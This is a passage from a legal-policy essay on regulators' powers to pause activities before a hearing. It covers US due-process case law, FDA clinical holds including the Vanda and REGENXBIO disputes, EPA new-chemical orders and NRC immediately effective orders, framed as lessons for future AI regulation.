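# Regulators' Powers to Pause an Activity on Suspicion of Risk: From FDA Clinical Holds to Immediately Effective NRC Orders, and What They Offer AI Law

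## What a pause power is, and what due process requires of it

A pause power is a regulator's legal authority to stop an activity temporarily, before any court or agency has adjudicated a violation. Regulators hold such powers over drug trials, nuclear plants, aircraft, mines, banks and food. Each use of the power is a pause order, and each law that grants the power sets a trigger, which is what the regulator must believe or show before issuing the order. The questions of how much evidence a stop should need and who should have to approve it are old in all of these fields but newer for artificial intelligence. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) finds that Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping an AI system, and that state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give no one the power to halt.

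A pause stops an activity while someone finds out whether a suspected danger is real. The regulator lifts it if the danger turns out to be slight or the operator fixes the fault. A pause is easily confused with harsher measures, which settle questions that a pause leaves open. A penalty punishes something already done, so the agency must first establish that the person did it. A permanent ban stops the activity for good. A final licence revocation ends the operator's permission, usually after a hearing on a full record.

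In practice, a pause can be hard to distinguish from a punishment. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how US federal agencies act, uses one word, "sanction", for fines, seizures, suspensions and revocations, as the Justice Department's 1947 manual on the act sets out in its chapter *Section 9—Sanctions and Powers*. A short suspension can also end before anyone hears the case, and calling it temporary hardly helps a person who has already served the punishment.

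### The ladder of proof

US law sorts evidence into rough levels of strength. The levels have names but no official percentages, and lawyers argue about where one ends and the next begins. An invented case helps show the differences. A plant on the edge of a town makes chlorine for swimming pools, and an inspector is worried about a valve on its storage tank.

| Standard | What it takes | At the chlorine plant |
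|---|---|---|
| Mere suspicion | A hunch, with no particular fact behind it | The manager seems evasive and the inspector dislikes the look of the place |
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, short of probable cause | The valve's maintenance log skips three months, and a worker mentions a smell |
| Probable cause | Facts that would lead a sensible person to believe the thing is so | A portable detector picks up chlorine beside the valve |
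| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not, after weighing both sides | Two experts disagree at a hearing, and the judge finds the crack slightly more likely than not |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | A laboratory photographs the crack, and the plant's own engineer has only a weak alternative explanation |

Preponderance of the evidence is the usual standard of proof in a civil lawsuit. Courts require a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence, for more serious civil matters, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. Criminal trials require the highest standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

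"Reasonable suspicion" comes from police law. According to the National Constitution Center's summary of *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court let officers stop a person whom they reasonably suspect of a crime, and frisk that person if they reasonably believe there is a weapon. LibreTexts' *Stop and Frisk* contrasts this with a full arrest, which still requires probable cause. A street stop is a kind of pause, but the analogy with regulation is loose because a stop lasts minutes, while a pause order can close a business for months.

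Safety statutes generally use other words. The federal surface-mining law uses the phrase "imminent danger to the health and safety of the public", in the passage that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee quoted in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980). The aviation statute at issue in *Go Leasing Inc v. National Transportation Safety Board* let the head of the Federal Aviation Administration revoke a certificate immediately on determining that "an emergency exists" and that safety required it. These phrases describe how grave and how near the danger must be. The ladder measures how sure the official must be that the danger exists, which a statute can leave vague even when it describes the danger exactly.

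### Why the Constitution allows a stop before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Property includes licences and jobs as well as goods. Due process normally requires notice and some chance to respond before the government acts, but the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions for more than a century. In *Lawton v. Steele* (1894) it upheld a New York law that let officers destroy illegal fishing nets without notice or a hearing, and in 1908 it relied on that ruling in a dispute about poultry.

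On October 2, 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded that a cold storage warehouse hand over 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone putrid, so they could destroy it. The company refused, saying the birds were sound and would keep for another three months, which left ample time for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the city's ordinance in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). The Court reasoned that selling rotten food endangers lives, and that a legislature may decide whether a hearing has to come first. It added that guarding the barrels in the meantime would cost money and might not work.

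The inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, however. The owner could sue them afterwards, and the inspectors would win only if a jury agreed that the food was bad. So the Court relied on the inspectors having to pay for a mistake, and did not ask how much evidence they needed when they acted. That check is weaker now because officials have broad immunities from personal suits.

The inspectors had also shut the whole warehouse, which held about two million dollars' worth of goods, until the company gave up the barrels. Strictly speaking, the shutdown was the pause in the case, since destroying the poultry would have been permanent. The Court said that the shutdown seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but it did not rule on the point because the company's lawyer had chosen not to press it.

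Four decades later the U.S. Supreme Court extended the reasoning to a product that nobody called dangerous. Between September and December 1948, federal officials made eleven seizures of Nutrilite, a supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins with added mineral tablets. They objected to the sales booklet, an early version of which credited Nutrilite with curing or greatly helping ailments from hay fever to deafness. The statute allowed repeated seizures without a hearing when the agency had probable cause to believe that the labelling would mislead buyers to their injury. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), the Court found this constitutional. It held that a hearing at some stage is enough where only property is at stake. The Court compared the agency to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that can indict a suspect without a hearing, even though an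 indictment can do severe harm.

*Ewing* gives a regulator less power than it first appears to. The agency's finding had no force of its own, because the Attorney General had to decide whether to sue, and every seizure opened a court case in which the distributor could defend the goods. Justice Robert Jackson's dissent also raised a problem that the majority did not address. The trial court had made forty-three findings of fact, in substance that the government had multiplied the seizures to injure the business before any trial. If seizures put a company out of business, a later hearing does little to help it.

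The test that courts now use came out of a case with no safety question in it. A man named Eldridge had drawn federal disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency, with a questionnaire from him and reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, told him that it thought his disability had ended. It invited him to respond, he did so in writing, and the payments stopped. Eldridge argued that he should have had an evidentiary hearing first. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, answered by weighing three factors:

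1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistaken deprivation, and how much further safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including what the extra procedure would cost in money and administration.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. The Court reasoned that he would receive full back pay if he won later, and that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on need. It thought that doctors' reports could be judged well enough on paper, and that hearings for everyone would be expensive, especially since the government would keep paying ineligible people while they waited. Powell admitted that the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year. Reviewers' reversals of the agency ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed. Powell called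 such rates relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, noted that the wait had led to foreclosure on the Eldridge home and left the family sleeping in one bed.

Mathews v. Eldridge, though influential, is an imperfect model for an emergency stop because Eldridge saw a summary of the evidence and could reply before his disability benefits ended. A regulator in a hurry may not allow that.

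### Probable cause first, a prompt hearing after

Two later cases concern suspensions of the kind a safety regulator might order. On June 22, 1976, a harness horse named Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York, and a urine test showed a drug. Its trainer, John Barchi, protested his innocence and took two lie-detector tests, which supported him. The state racing board still suspended him for 15 days, under a rule that presumed the trainer at least negligent unless he could show otherwise.

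In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend a trainer before a hearing, because the test gave it probable cause and an expert's word, "although untested and not beyond error", was reliable enough at that point. But the Court found Barchi's suspension unconstitutional because the law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards. New York law set no date for the hearing and gave the board up to 30 days after it to decide, so a trainer could easily serve all 15 days of a suspension before the state had to prove anything.

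The second case, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), concerned how soon a hearing and decision must follow a suspension. In December 1986, a grand jury indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him the next month without a hearing. Under the statute, he was entitled to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after the hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously accepted even the full 90 days. It said that in limited cases that demand prompt action, the government may act before holding a hearing if its interest is important and there is "substantial assurance" that the deprivation has a basis. How long the government may delay the hearing and decision depends on the harm the delay does to the person, the government's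 reasons for it, and the chance that the interim decision was wrong.

The FDIC could suspend a banker only after formal criminal charges. Once there were charges, it was enough that the banker's continued service "may pose a threat" to depositors or to public confidence, which looks like a very low threshold. In *Mallen*, a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause, and the Court relied heavily on that finding. The case therefore gives only partial support to a regulator that acts on its own suspicion before any outside body has looked at the facts.

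The closest match to a pause order in the everyday sense comes from mining. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that lets federal officials order a surface mine to stop at once, with a hearing afterward. None of these decisions upholds or rules out a pause based on reasonable suspicion alone, and the Court has never set a minimum standard of evidence for all cases. A pause is on the firmest legal ground when it is based on probable cause and followed by a prompt hearing. A legislature that wants a lower standard would be relying on the size of the danger to justify it.

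### The health and safety exception for licences

Congress has added a rule of its own for licence holders. Under section 558(c) of *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, which now contains the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally give the holder a written warning and a chance to put things right before it suspends or revokes a licence. It may skip the warning if the holder acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The 1947 manual, in *Section 9—Sanctions and Powers*, gives the example of an aviation authority that suspends a pilot's licence while it investigates an air accident, before anyone has shown that the pilot did anything wrong.

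This exception applies only to licences, so it does not cover an activity that needs no licence. It also does not create a pause power. Section 558(b) forbids any sanction that is outside the agency's delegated jurisdiction or not authorised by law, so an agency must find its authority to stop an activity elsewhere. The exception in section 558(c) then lets the agency act without first giving a warning.

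### The three factors at the chlorine plant

Suppose the inspector's detector has picked up chlorine beside the valve and the agency closes the plant that afternoon. The private interest is heavy, because the owner loses $200,000 a day and, unlike Eldridge, will not be repaid if the agency turns out to be wrong. On the risk of error, the detector reading resembles the urine test in Barchi's case, since both are expert evidence, quick and usually right. A brief safeguard, such as giving the plant's engineer two hours to show that the gas came from a cleaning tank, might catch most of the mistakes. A full hearing would take ten days. The government's interest is in protecting the town downwind.

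Some invented figures show how the factors pull against each other. If the valve really is failing, say it has a 5% chance of bursting during those ten days, and a burst would do $200 million of harm. Waiting for the hearing then carries an expected cost of $10 million if the valve is bad. Closing first wastes $2 million if the valve is sound. Write *p* for the probability that the valve is bad. Counting only mistaken closures as a loss to the owner, closing first is the better bet when

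*p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 2

which means whenever *p* is above one sixth, or about 17%. That is far below "more likely than not". If a burst would do only $20 million of harm, the break-even point rises to two thirds. It also rises to two thirds if the harm stays at $200 million but the later hearing slips from day 10 to day 100, because a mistaken closure then costs $20 million. On these figures a slow hearing weakens the case for closing first as much as a tenfold smaller hazard does.

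Courts do not do the calculation this way, and most of the inputs for a real plant would be guesses. For a new technology, they would be even less reliable. Much of the disagreement about pause powers is over what the law should do when nobody can estimate *p* reliably.

### Three positions

One answer is to pause until the operator shows that the activity is safe. The regulator then needs little evidence of danger, because a lack of information about the risks is itself a reason to stop. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can hold up a drug trial on that ground. The strength of the operator's due process claim depends partly on what permission it already had. Barchi had a protected interest because New York could suspend his licence only on a showing of fault. Someone who has never had permission to start, or whose permission always depended on continuing proof of safety,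 probably has a weaker claim.

Another position is to pause on adequate evidence and hold the hearing later. The regulator must have facts to support the order before it acts, and the operator gets a prompt chance to contest them while the order stays in force. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its own test "adequate evidence", a standard close to probable cause. This position fits the trainer's and the banker's cases best. It works poorly for a hazard that gives no measurable sign until it is too late.

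The remaining position is that an agency may pause an activity only with a judge's order. This responds to Jackson's worry that an agency can ruin a business before anyone neutral has looked at the case. The Constitution does not generally require such an order where only property is at stake, since *Ewing* allows officials to use their discretion before any judicial inquiry, but a legislature may require one. The added danger depends on how fast the judge can rule. At the chlorine plant, waiting for an order the same evening would add almost no danger, while ten days of briefs would leave the town exposed for as long as a full hearing would.

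## Pausing until the operator shows safety: the FDA clinical hold

A company that wants to test a new drug in people knows more about that drug than anyone else, because it made the compound, chose which animal studies to run and holds the results. It also profits if the trial succeeds, while the participants bear most of the physical risk. These facts are the strongest argument for making an operator show safety before it starts. If doubt counted in favour of starting, a sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for a trial) could benefit from skipping the experiment most likely to reveal a problem, because a regulator can hardly point to a danger that nobody has looked for. When doubt counts against starting, the sponsor has to supply the missing evidence, and has a reason to do so quickly because delay costs it money.

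The argument for a hold is strongest before anyone has taken a dose, because nobody depends on the drug yet and an injured volunteer may never recover. It is weaker when patients are already taking the drug or have a disease that gets worse while they wait.

US law bans distributing a new drug across state lines without the FDA's approval, but Congress made a limited exception so that sponsors could gather the data they need to get that approval. A federal district court described this scheme in 2020 in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (FindLaw). A sponsor that wants to run a trial is asking for an exemption from the ban, so its due process claim is probably weaker than a licence holder's.

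### From the filing to the first dose

To start a trial, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application, or IND, which describes the planned trial and reports findings from laboratory and animal studies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the trial may begin without FDA approval 30 days after the agency receives the IND, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. The sponsor's burden is therefore less absolute than "until the operator shows safety" suggests, because the FDA has to find a deficiency before the sponsor has to correct it.

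The FDA has only thirty days to review a file of this kind. Its *SOPP 8201* (2026) is the staff procedure for holds at the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which handles vaccines and gene therapies. Reviewers aim to ask the sponsor for missing information by day 21. A project manager passes the team's recommendation to the director of the clinical division at least two business days before the deadline, and the director decides without involving a judge or outside panel.

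For a Phase 1 trial, usually a drug's first small test in people, the rules in the eCFR give the FDA five grounds for a hold:

- participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
- the investigators lack the training or experience to run the trial;
- the investigator brochure, which tells the trial's doctors about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
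- the IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks to participants;
- the trial concerns a life-threatening disease and shuts out men or women who could have children, because of a possible reproductive risk.

In Phase 2 and Phase 3, when larger trials test whether the drug works, the FDA may also impose a hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". The agency has more grounds for stopping trials without a proper comparison group. For example, it can stop one that is drawing patients away from a better study, or one that the commissioner decides is not in the public interest.

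The FDA's power to impose a hold for insufficient information makes this regime distinctive, and it fits awkwardly on the ladder of proof. The official needs to be sure only that information is missing, and can often establish that with little dispute by reading the file. Calling this weak evidence is a little misleading, because the FDA may have excellent evidence that the information is missing. There is more room for dispute over what counts as "sufficient", which the agency interprets case by case. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives some examples of insufficient information, including animal studies that do not cover the planned dose or duration and an impurity profile too vague to judge the hazard.

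Congress has also put the power in statute, at 21 U.S.C. 355(i)(3). According to the *Vanda* opinion on FindLaw, the FDA may impose a hold "at any time" if it specifies the basis. One basis is that the trial poses an unreasonable risk to the safety of its participants. The FDA's rules apply the same grounds to proposed and ongoing trials, so a sponsor gets no extra protection from having already started.

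Once a trial is running, most of what the FDA knows about it comes from the sponsor. Under the rules in the eCFR, a sponsor must promptly investigate all the safety information it receives. If it finds that an event it first thought unreportable must be reported, it has 15 calendar days to tell the agency. A report does not count as an admission that the drug did harm, which removes one reason not to report. A sponsor that concludes that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the affected trials within five working days. Without these duties, the FDA's power to pause trials would be much less useful, because the agency would often lack the information it needs to act.

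### The call, the letter and the reply

Before it imposes a hold, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. In its guidance on responses to holds, the FDA reported that these discussions avert most potential holds, particularly when the problem is inadequate patient monitoring.

If the talks fail, the FDA usually imposes the hold by telephoning the sponsor. The hold takes effect with the call, in which the FDA must identify the trials covered and briefly explain why. A full hold stops all clinical work under the IND, while a partial hold stops one trial or part of one, such as doses above a certain level. If a trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is already running, the sponsor may not enrol new participants, and those already enrolled should come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their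 own safety.

The division director then has 30 days to send a written explanation of the hold. The FDA first proposed 15 days but doubled the period in its 1987 final rule. The sponsor answers with a complete response, which must address every issue in the explanation, and the FDA has another 30 days to lift the hold or say why not. Congress wrote this second deadline into the statute in 1997.

| Stage | The FDA's time limit | If the FDA misses it |
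|---|---|---|
| New IND | 30 days after receipt | The trial may begin |
| Written reasons for a hold | 30 days after the hold | The hold stays in force |
| Answer to a complete response | 30 days after receipt | The hold stays in force, and the FDA telephones to discuss progress |

A trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond to the sponsor's application, but once the agency imposes a hold, the trial stays paused until the agency lifts it. A sponsor that waits for the FDA's letter explaining the hold and answers it the same day can still lose 60 days without the agency missing a deadline, and most sponsors will need more time to run an experiment or rewrite a protocol. The FDA also decides whether a response is complete. It has up to 30 days to tell the sponsor that something is missing, and its deadline for ruling on the hold runs only from the day it receives a complete response. In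 *Mallen* the Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for the suspended banker, but he was entitled to a hearing and a decision within that time, whereas a sponsor has no right to a hearing at any point during a hold.

The FDA has not recently changed the grounds for a clinical hold. The eCFR shows no amendments to the hold rule after 2009, and the changes in 2025 and 2026 were to the biologics center's staff procedure. According to the revision list in FDA's *SOPP 8201*, the center told reviewers in February 2025 to consult its regulatory operations office before imposing a hold because a study excludes people who could have children. On January 14, 2026, it added steps for cases where the sponsor cannot be reached and for INDs that rely on another company's confidential file. It also stopped notifying senior leadership of holds, which makes the division director's judgment matter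 a little more, though the director already had the final say.

### Appeals

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask for reconsideration, but the trial stays paused in the meantime. The sponsor takes procedural disputes, such as trouble scheduling a meeting, to the review division and then to an ombudsman. It takes scientific disputes to the officials who reviewed the IND and may ask for a meeting with their managers. It can bring its own consultants and suggest that the FDA invite outside experts, but the agency decides whether to invite them.

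Companies asked for more than this when the FDA drew up the rules. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, which explained the final version in 1987, records a request for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold, longer notice of any other, and a guaranteed conversation with the responsible official before the hold took effect. The agency refused, pointing out that a trial can begin 30 days after the filing and that a sponsor can then change it substantially without advance notice, so reviewers have to be able to act quickly and informally. That is a fair answer when a trial is about to start, but it hardly explains why a sponsor should not get a hearing in the months after the hold.

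The FDA must follow more steps to terminate an IND than to impose a hold. It must normally propose termination in writing, give the sponsor 30 days to explain or correct the problem, and offer a formal hearing if it rejects the answer. It can terminate immediately only if it concludes that the trial presents "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", and it must then offer a hearing on whether to reinstate the IND. This difference rests on the assumption that a hold is milder because it is temporary, but nothing in the rule limits how long a hold can last. If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA may move the IND to inactive status, and after five inactive years it may terminate the IND. The sponsor can object at both stages.

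The remaining way to challenge a hold is to sue. A court reviews the hold under the Administrative Procedure Act, mainly by asking whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and rationally explained its decision.

### Vanda's dog study

Vanda Pharmaceuticals was testing tradipitant for gastroparesis, a chronic but nonfatal digestive disorder that causes nausea and vomiting. In September 2016 it filed an investigational new drug application for a four-week trial and submitted toxicity studies that had lasted six months in rats and three months in dogs. The FDA let the trial proceed. When Vanda proposed a 12-month extension in April 2018, the agency said it would first need a nine-month study in a non-rodent animal. Vanda cut the extension to eight weeks, and the FDA agreed. The company then asked twice more for 12 months, and on December 19, 2018, the agency placed a partial clinical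 hold on the longer trial.

The FDA allowed Vanda to give the drug to people for about three months, roughly as long as it had been tested in dogs. This was a reasonable way to apply the burden of proof, because the FDA did not stop all human testing and told Vanda exactly which experiment it needed to run before longer trials.

Vanda did not want to run that experiment and sued in February 2019, arguing that the FDA had given no adequate scientific basis for the hold and had treated an international guideline as binding law. Just over a week later, the agency asked the court to return the decision to it for a better explanation. It also asked to keep the hold in place meanwhile, as the FDA Law Blog's *A Doggone Shame for Vanda* noted. The court agreed in March, saying that this would let the FDA "cure its mistakes". The agency then gave a much longer justification. It wrote that the three-month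 dog studies had already shown signs of toxicity, and that it needed to know whether those signs got worse with longer exposure before people took the drug for a year.

The court ruled for the FDA in a 2020 opinion, available on FindLaw. It held that the statute allows the agency to impose a hold without hearing any contrary argument from the sponsor. Vanda complained that the FDA had added new studies to the record while ignoring Vanda's. The court replied that the company could have submitted its evidence with a written request to lift the hold, a route Vanda had called "redundant and pointless", and had an answer within 30 days.

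The court said that it deferred most to the FDA on scientific questions. Vanda argued that nobody had shown that dog studies predict harm in people. The court answered that the legal scheme is based on the assumption that animal results have some bearing on humans, so Vanda was really disagreeing with Congress. It also cited a paper in the record reporting that longer dog studies revealed toxicity absent from the rodent studies in 62.5% of cases. Vanda had found a 2005 memo in which an FDA official saw no significant adverse effects in one tradipitant study, but the memo did not help its case because the same official had written that the study did not adequately characterise the drug's toxicity.

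This is one trial court's decision, and Vanda's facts were unusually weak because, months before the formal hold, the FDA had named the missing study. Even so, the case suggests what court review adds to the clinical hold process. The lawsuit got Vanda the proper explanation that the original letter lacked. The judge did not independently assess whether the 12-month trial was too dangerous, and the hold stayed in force for the year or so that the case took.

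Vanda later won a narrower dispute inside the agency. A partial hold had limited one of its protocols for tradipitant in motion sickness to 90 doses, as RTTNews' *FDA Removes Partial Clinical Hold On Tradipitant For Motion Sickness* reported. Vanda filed a formal dispute, and leaders of the FDA's drug center lifted the limit after reviewing the matter again under a framework that the company and the agency had set up in October 2025. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*, the FDA accepted that motion sickness is a passing reaction rather than a chronic condition, so people would take the drug only when needed. That reasoning does not change the agency's position on continuous long-term use.

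### One tumour and two gene therapies

The Vanda dispute was about a study that nobody had done, but the FDA's January 2026 holds on two gene therapies began with a tumour. The holds show how far the agency will extend a suspicion about one product to another.

RGX-111 and RGX-121 are gene therapies for Hurler syndrome and Hunter syndrome, rare inherited diseases in which the body lacks an enzyme and waste builds up in the organs, including the brain. Children with severe Hunter syndrome show developmental delay by 18 to 24 months of age. A single dose of each therapy delivers a working copy of the missing gene to the central nervous system. REGENXBIO (2026), which developed both, announced on January 28 that a routine brain scan had found a tumour in a five-year-old who had received RGX-111 four years earlier. The child had no symptoms. After surgeons removed the tumour, a preliminary genetic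 analysis found DNA from the therapy's viral carrier inserted in the child's genome, and the insertion was associated with overactivity of a gene that can promote cancer. The company said the tumour's cause remained unproved.

The FDA put both RGX-111 and RGX-121 on hold, citing the similarity of the products and the patients and a risk common to both trials. Curran Simpson, the company's chief executive, said he was surprised. Nobody had reported a tumour in the nine other recipients of RGX-111 or the 32 recipients of RGX-121, some of whom had received it nearly seven years before. Simpson said that the two products were separate therapies and that boys with Hunter syndrome would continue to decline during a delay.

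A clean record in 32 patients is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that RGX-121 causes a tumour in a fraction *r* of the people who receive it. The chance of seeing none in 32 patients is

(1 − *r*)³²

which is about 5% when *r* is 9%. By the usual statistical convention, then, the record could not rule out a tumour rate of almost one in eleven. Even that is generous to the drug, because any boy treated less than four years earlier had not yet reached the point at which the other child's tumour turned up. The single case in ten for RGX-111 is just as hard to read. It fits a true rate well under 1%, and it also fits one above 40%.

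On the ladder, the FDA had at least reasonable suspicion about RGX-111, because the insertion beside a cancer-promoting gene is a specific fact that suggests how the therapy could have done harm. Its concern about RGX-121 rested on an analogy to RGX-111. A rule requiring probable cause might well have allowed the hold on RGX-111 and blocked the one on RGX-121. The distinction matters much less under the hold rules, because uncertainty about a shared risk can itself mean that the FDA lacks the information to assess it.

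The FDA placed the hold on RGX-121 weeks before it was due to decide whether to approve the drug (Fierce Biotech, *FDA puts clinical hold on Regenxbio gene therapies weeks before approval ruling*). On February 7 the agency rejected the application. The gene-therapy database SCGE attributes the rejection to problems with the eligibility criteria, the comparison group and the substitute measure of benefit. These problems concern whether the company had shown that the drug works, so the hold was probably not what kept RGX-121 off the market that spring.

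REGENXBIO reported with its quarterly results that the FDA had lifted the hold on RGX-121 by May 14, about three and a half months after the hold was announced. In June the agency also backed away from its rejection of the drug. Gardner (2026), in *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*, described this as part of a wider effort to clear up rejections that seemed to contradict the FDA's earlier agreements with drugmakers. On August 6 REGENXBIO said it was on track to resubmit the application by the end of September.

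Eighteen days later the company announced a second hold on RGX-121. After the trouble with RGX-111, it had expanded its monitoring to include spine and brain scans, and the new scans found a small nodule or cyst on the spines of five boys treated three to six years earlier. The boys were well, and radiologists thought the growths were probably benign. No brain scan showed a mass. REGENXBIO no longer expected to resubmit soon. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) describes the hold as the latest in a year of regulatory setbacks for the drug.

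The five nodules do not establish that the FDA's suspicion in January was right. Doctors do not normally scan the spines of children with Hunter syndrome, so nobody knows how many untreated boys have the same growths. A geneticist quoted by the company thought they might be part of the disease. Closer screening also tends to find more abnormalities, some of them harmless. The nodules came to light because the company added spinal scans in response to the RGX-111 hold. Longer follow-up is needed to tell whether they are a warning sign or unrelated to the drug, and under this regime the drug remains on hold in the meantime.

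The holds also protected only the children who had not yet received a dose, because a gene therapy, unlike a daily pill, cannot be withdrawn once given. For the children already treated, the useful measure was the scanning.

### New chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies a similar principle to industrial chemicals. A manufacturer must notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. Under section 5(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016, the EPA must issue an order if the available information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation of the chemical's effects. It must also issue one if, without that information, the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. The agency may not weigh the chemical's economic benefits when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

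The EPA's review of new chemicals goes further than a clinical hold in two respects. First, the EPA must act when it finds a gap in the data, whereas the FDA may choose whether to impose a hold. Second, since 2016 a manufacturer has had to wait for the EPA's decision even after the review period runs out, although the EPA must refund the fee if it is late. One argument for the stricter default is that trial participants agree to a risk after being told about it, while the neighbours of a chemical plant are usually not asked.

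The EPA's orders are often less strict, however. The act requires the agency to prohibit or limit the chemical only as far as necessary to protect against the risk. In practice, the EPA and the manufacturer frequently negotiate an order that lets production begin under conditions, such as protective equipment for workers or a ban on releases to water, while the company gathers the missing data. Vanda's partial hold likewise let some activity continue. Both examples suggest that a regulator can put the burden of proof on the operator without stopping everything, provided that the activity can be divided and some parts are safe enough to continue.

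### Missing paperwork and delayed treatments

Drug companies have objected to clinical holds since before the FDA's rules on them were adopted. Some of the comments that the FDA answered in 1987 argued that the agency should not stop a trial because it disliked the science. One said that nobody should interrupt a study on which a sponsor has spent heavily without "a well-founded concern for the safety of study subjects". The complaint has lasted because many holds involve no injured patient. In *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, the National Institutes of Health warns small companies that a hold can add greatly to the time and cost of developing a drug. It says the most common reason for a hold is product quality, which usually means questions about how the company makes the drug and what else the product contains.

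In this field, though, the paperwork is most of the safety evidence. Before a first trial there are no human results, and if an impurity test is missing, nobody knows what the volunteers would be injecting. The FDA answered objections about trial design in 1987 by saying that the words "clearly deficient" deliberately set it a heavy burden, and that a trial that cannot yield an answer exposes people to risk for nothing. It added that stopping such a trial saves the sponsor time in the long run. That last point is convenient for the agency, and a sponsor might prefer to judge it for itself, but the argument about pointless risk seems right.

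The reply is weaker on delay. A two-month delay matters little to a healthy volunteer, but a boy with Hunter syndrome may permanently lose abilities in that time, and his parents might reasonably accept a 5% risk of a treatable tumour to prevent that. The word "unreasonable" lets the FDA take this into account, and its staff may well do so, but their incentives favour caution. If a child in a trial dies after reviewers ignored a warning, the officials who let the trial continue are easy to identify. If children decline during a hold that proves unnecessary, it is much harder to see that the hold caused it, and the hold rules do not require anyone to estimate or record that harm.

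One of the 1987 comments proposed that a hold take effect at once where the safety or rights of participants were at stake, and in every other case only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing. The FDA rejected this compromise along with the other requests for more procedure. It would have helped a sponsor whose trial was merely badly designed, but not Vanda or the boys waiting for RGX-121, because the holds in both cases rested on safety. A prompt hearing after the hold began, conducted by someone other than the official who imposed it, would be more useful in cases like theirs.

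## Pausing on adequate evidence: the NRC's immediately effective orders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants and many other civilian uses of radioactive material, can stop an activity as abruptly as the FDA can. However, the agency must already have real evidence when it issues the order, because missing information alone is not sufficient grounds. If the recipient objects, the agency must defend that evidence soon afterwards.

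This arrangement suits an activity already running under a licence. A power company has built the plant, hired the operators and promised the electricity, so a mistaken shutdown usually costs more than a late start would. But a fault in a working reactor may need action before a hearing can be held. Letting the regulator act first deals with that danger, and requiring evidence beforehand should prevent most orders based only on a hunch. An early challenge then shortens any mistaken shutdowns that still occur. It should also make officials check the facts more carefully, because they expect to have to defend the order soon after issuing it.

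### From the order to the hearing

Section 2.202 of the NRC's rules, published in the eCFR as *Orders*, sets out the procedure. An order must allege a violation, or "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that justify it, and must specify what the NRC proposes to do. Ordinarily the recipient can contest an order before it takes effect. The NRC may make an order take effect immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful, but it must give its reasons.

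These triggers closely follow the exceptions for licences in the Administrative Procedure Act. The power comes from section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), and immediately effective orders have been part of the NRC's rules since 1962.

Wilfulness is an odd trigger for a pause, because a person can break a rule on purpose without putting anyone in immediate danger. The Commission defends this trigger by arguing that its whole system depends on licensees and their employees acting with integrity and telling it the truth. That is a good reason to distrust someone who breaks the rules deliberately, but a weaker one for ordering a pause without waiting a few weeks for a hearing, unless the person could do harm in that time.

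The recipient normally has 20 days to answer the order under oath and may demand a hearing on whether the order should stand. Other people whom the order may harm can also ask for a hearing. A recipient who consents to the order gives up the hearing and any later challenge in court. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three judges within the agency, usually holds the hearing, and the NRC's staff is one of the parties. The board must move quickly, but it can postpone the hearing for good cause, such as a criminal investigation.

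The recipient can seek a faster remedy by moving to set aside the order's immediate effectiveness, either with the answer or earlier. If the motion succeeds, the order loses its force until the full hearing but remains in dispute. The recipient must argue that the order, including the need for immediate effect, rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and not on adequate evidence, and must give detailed reasons and attach affidavits or other evidence.

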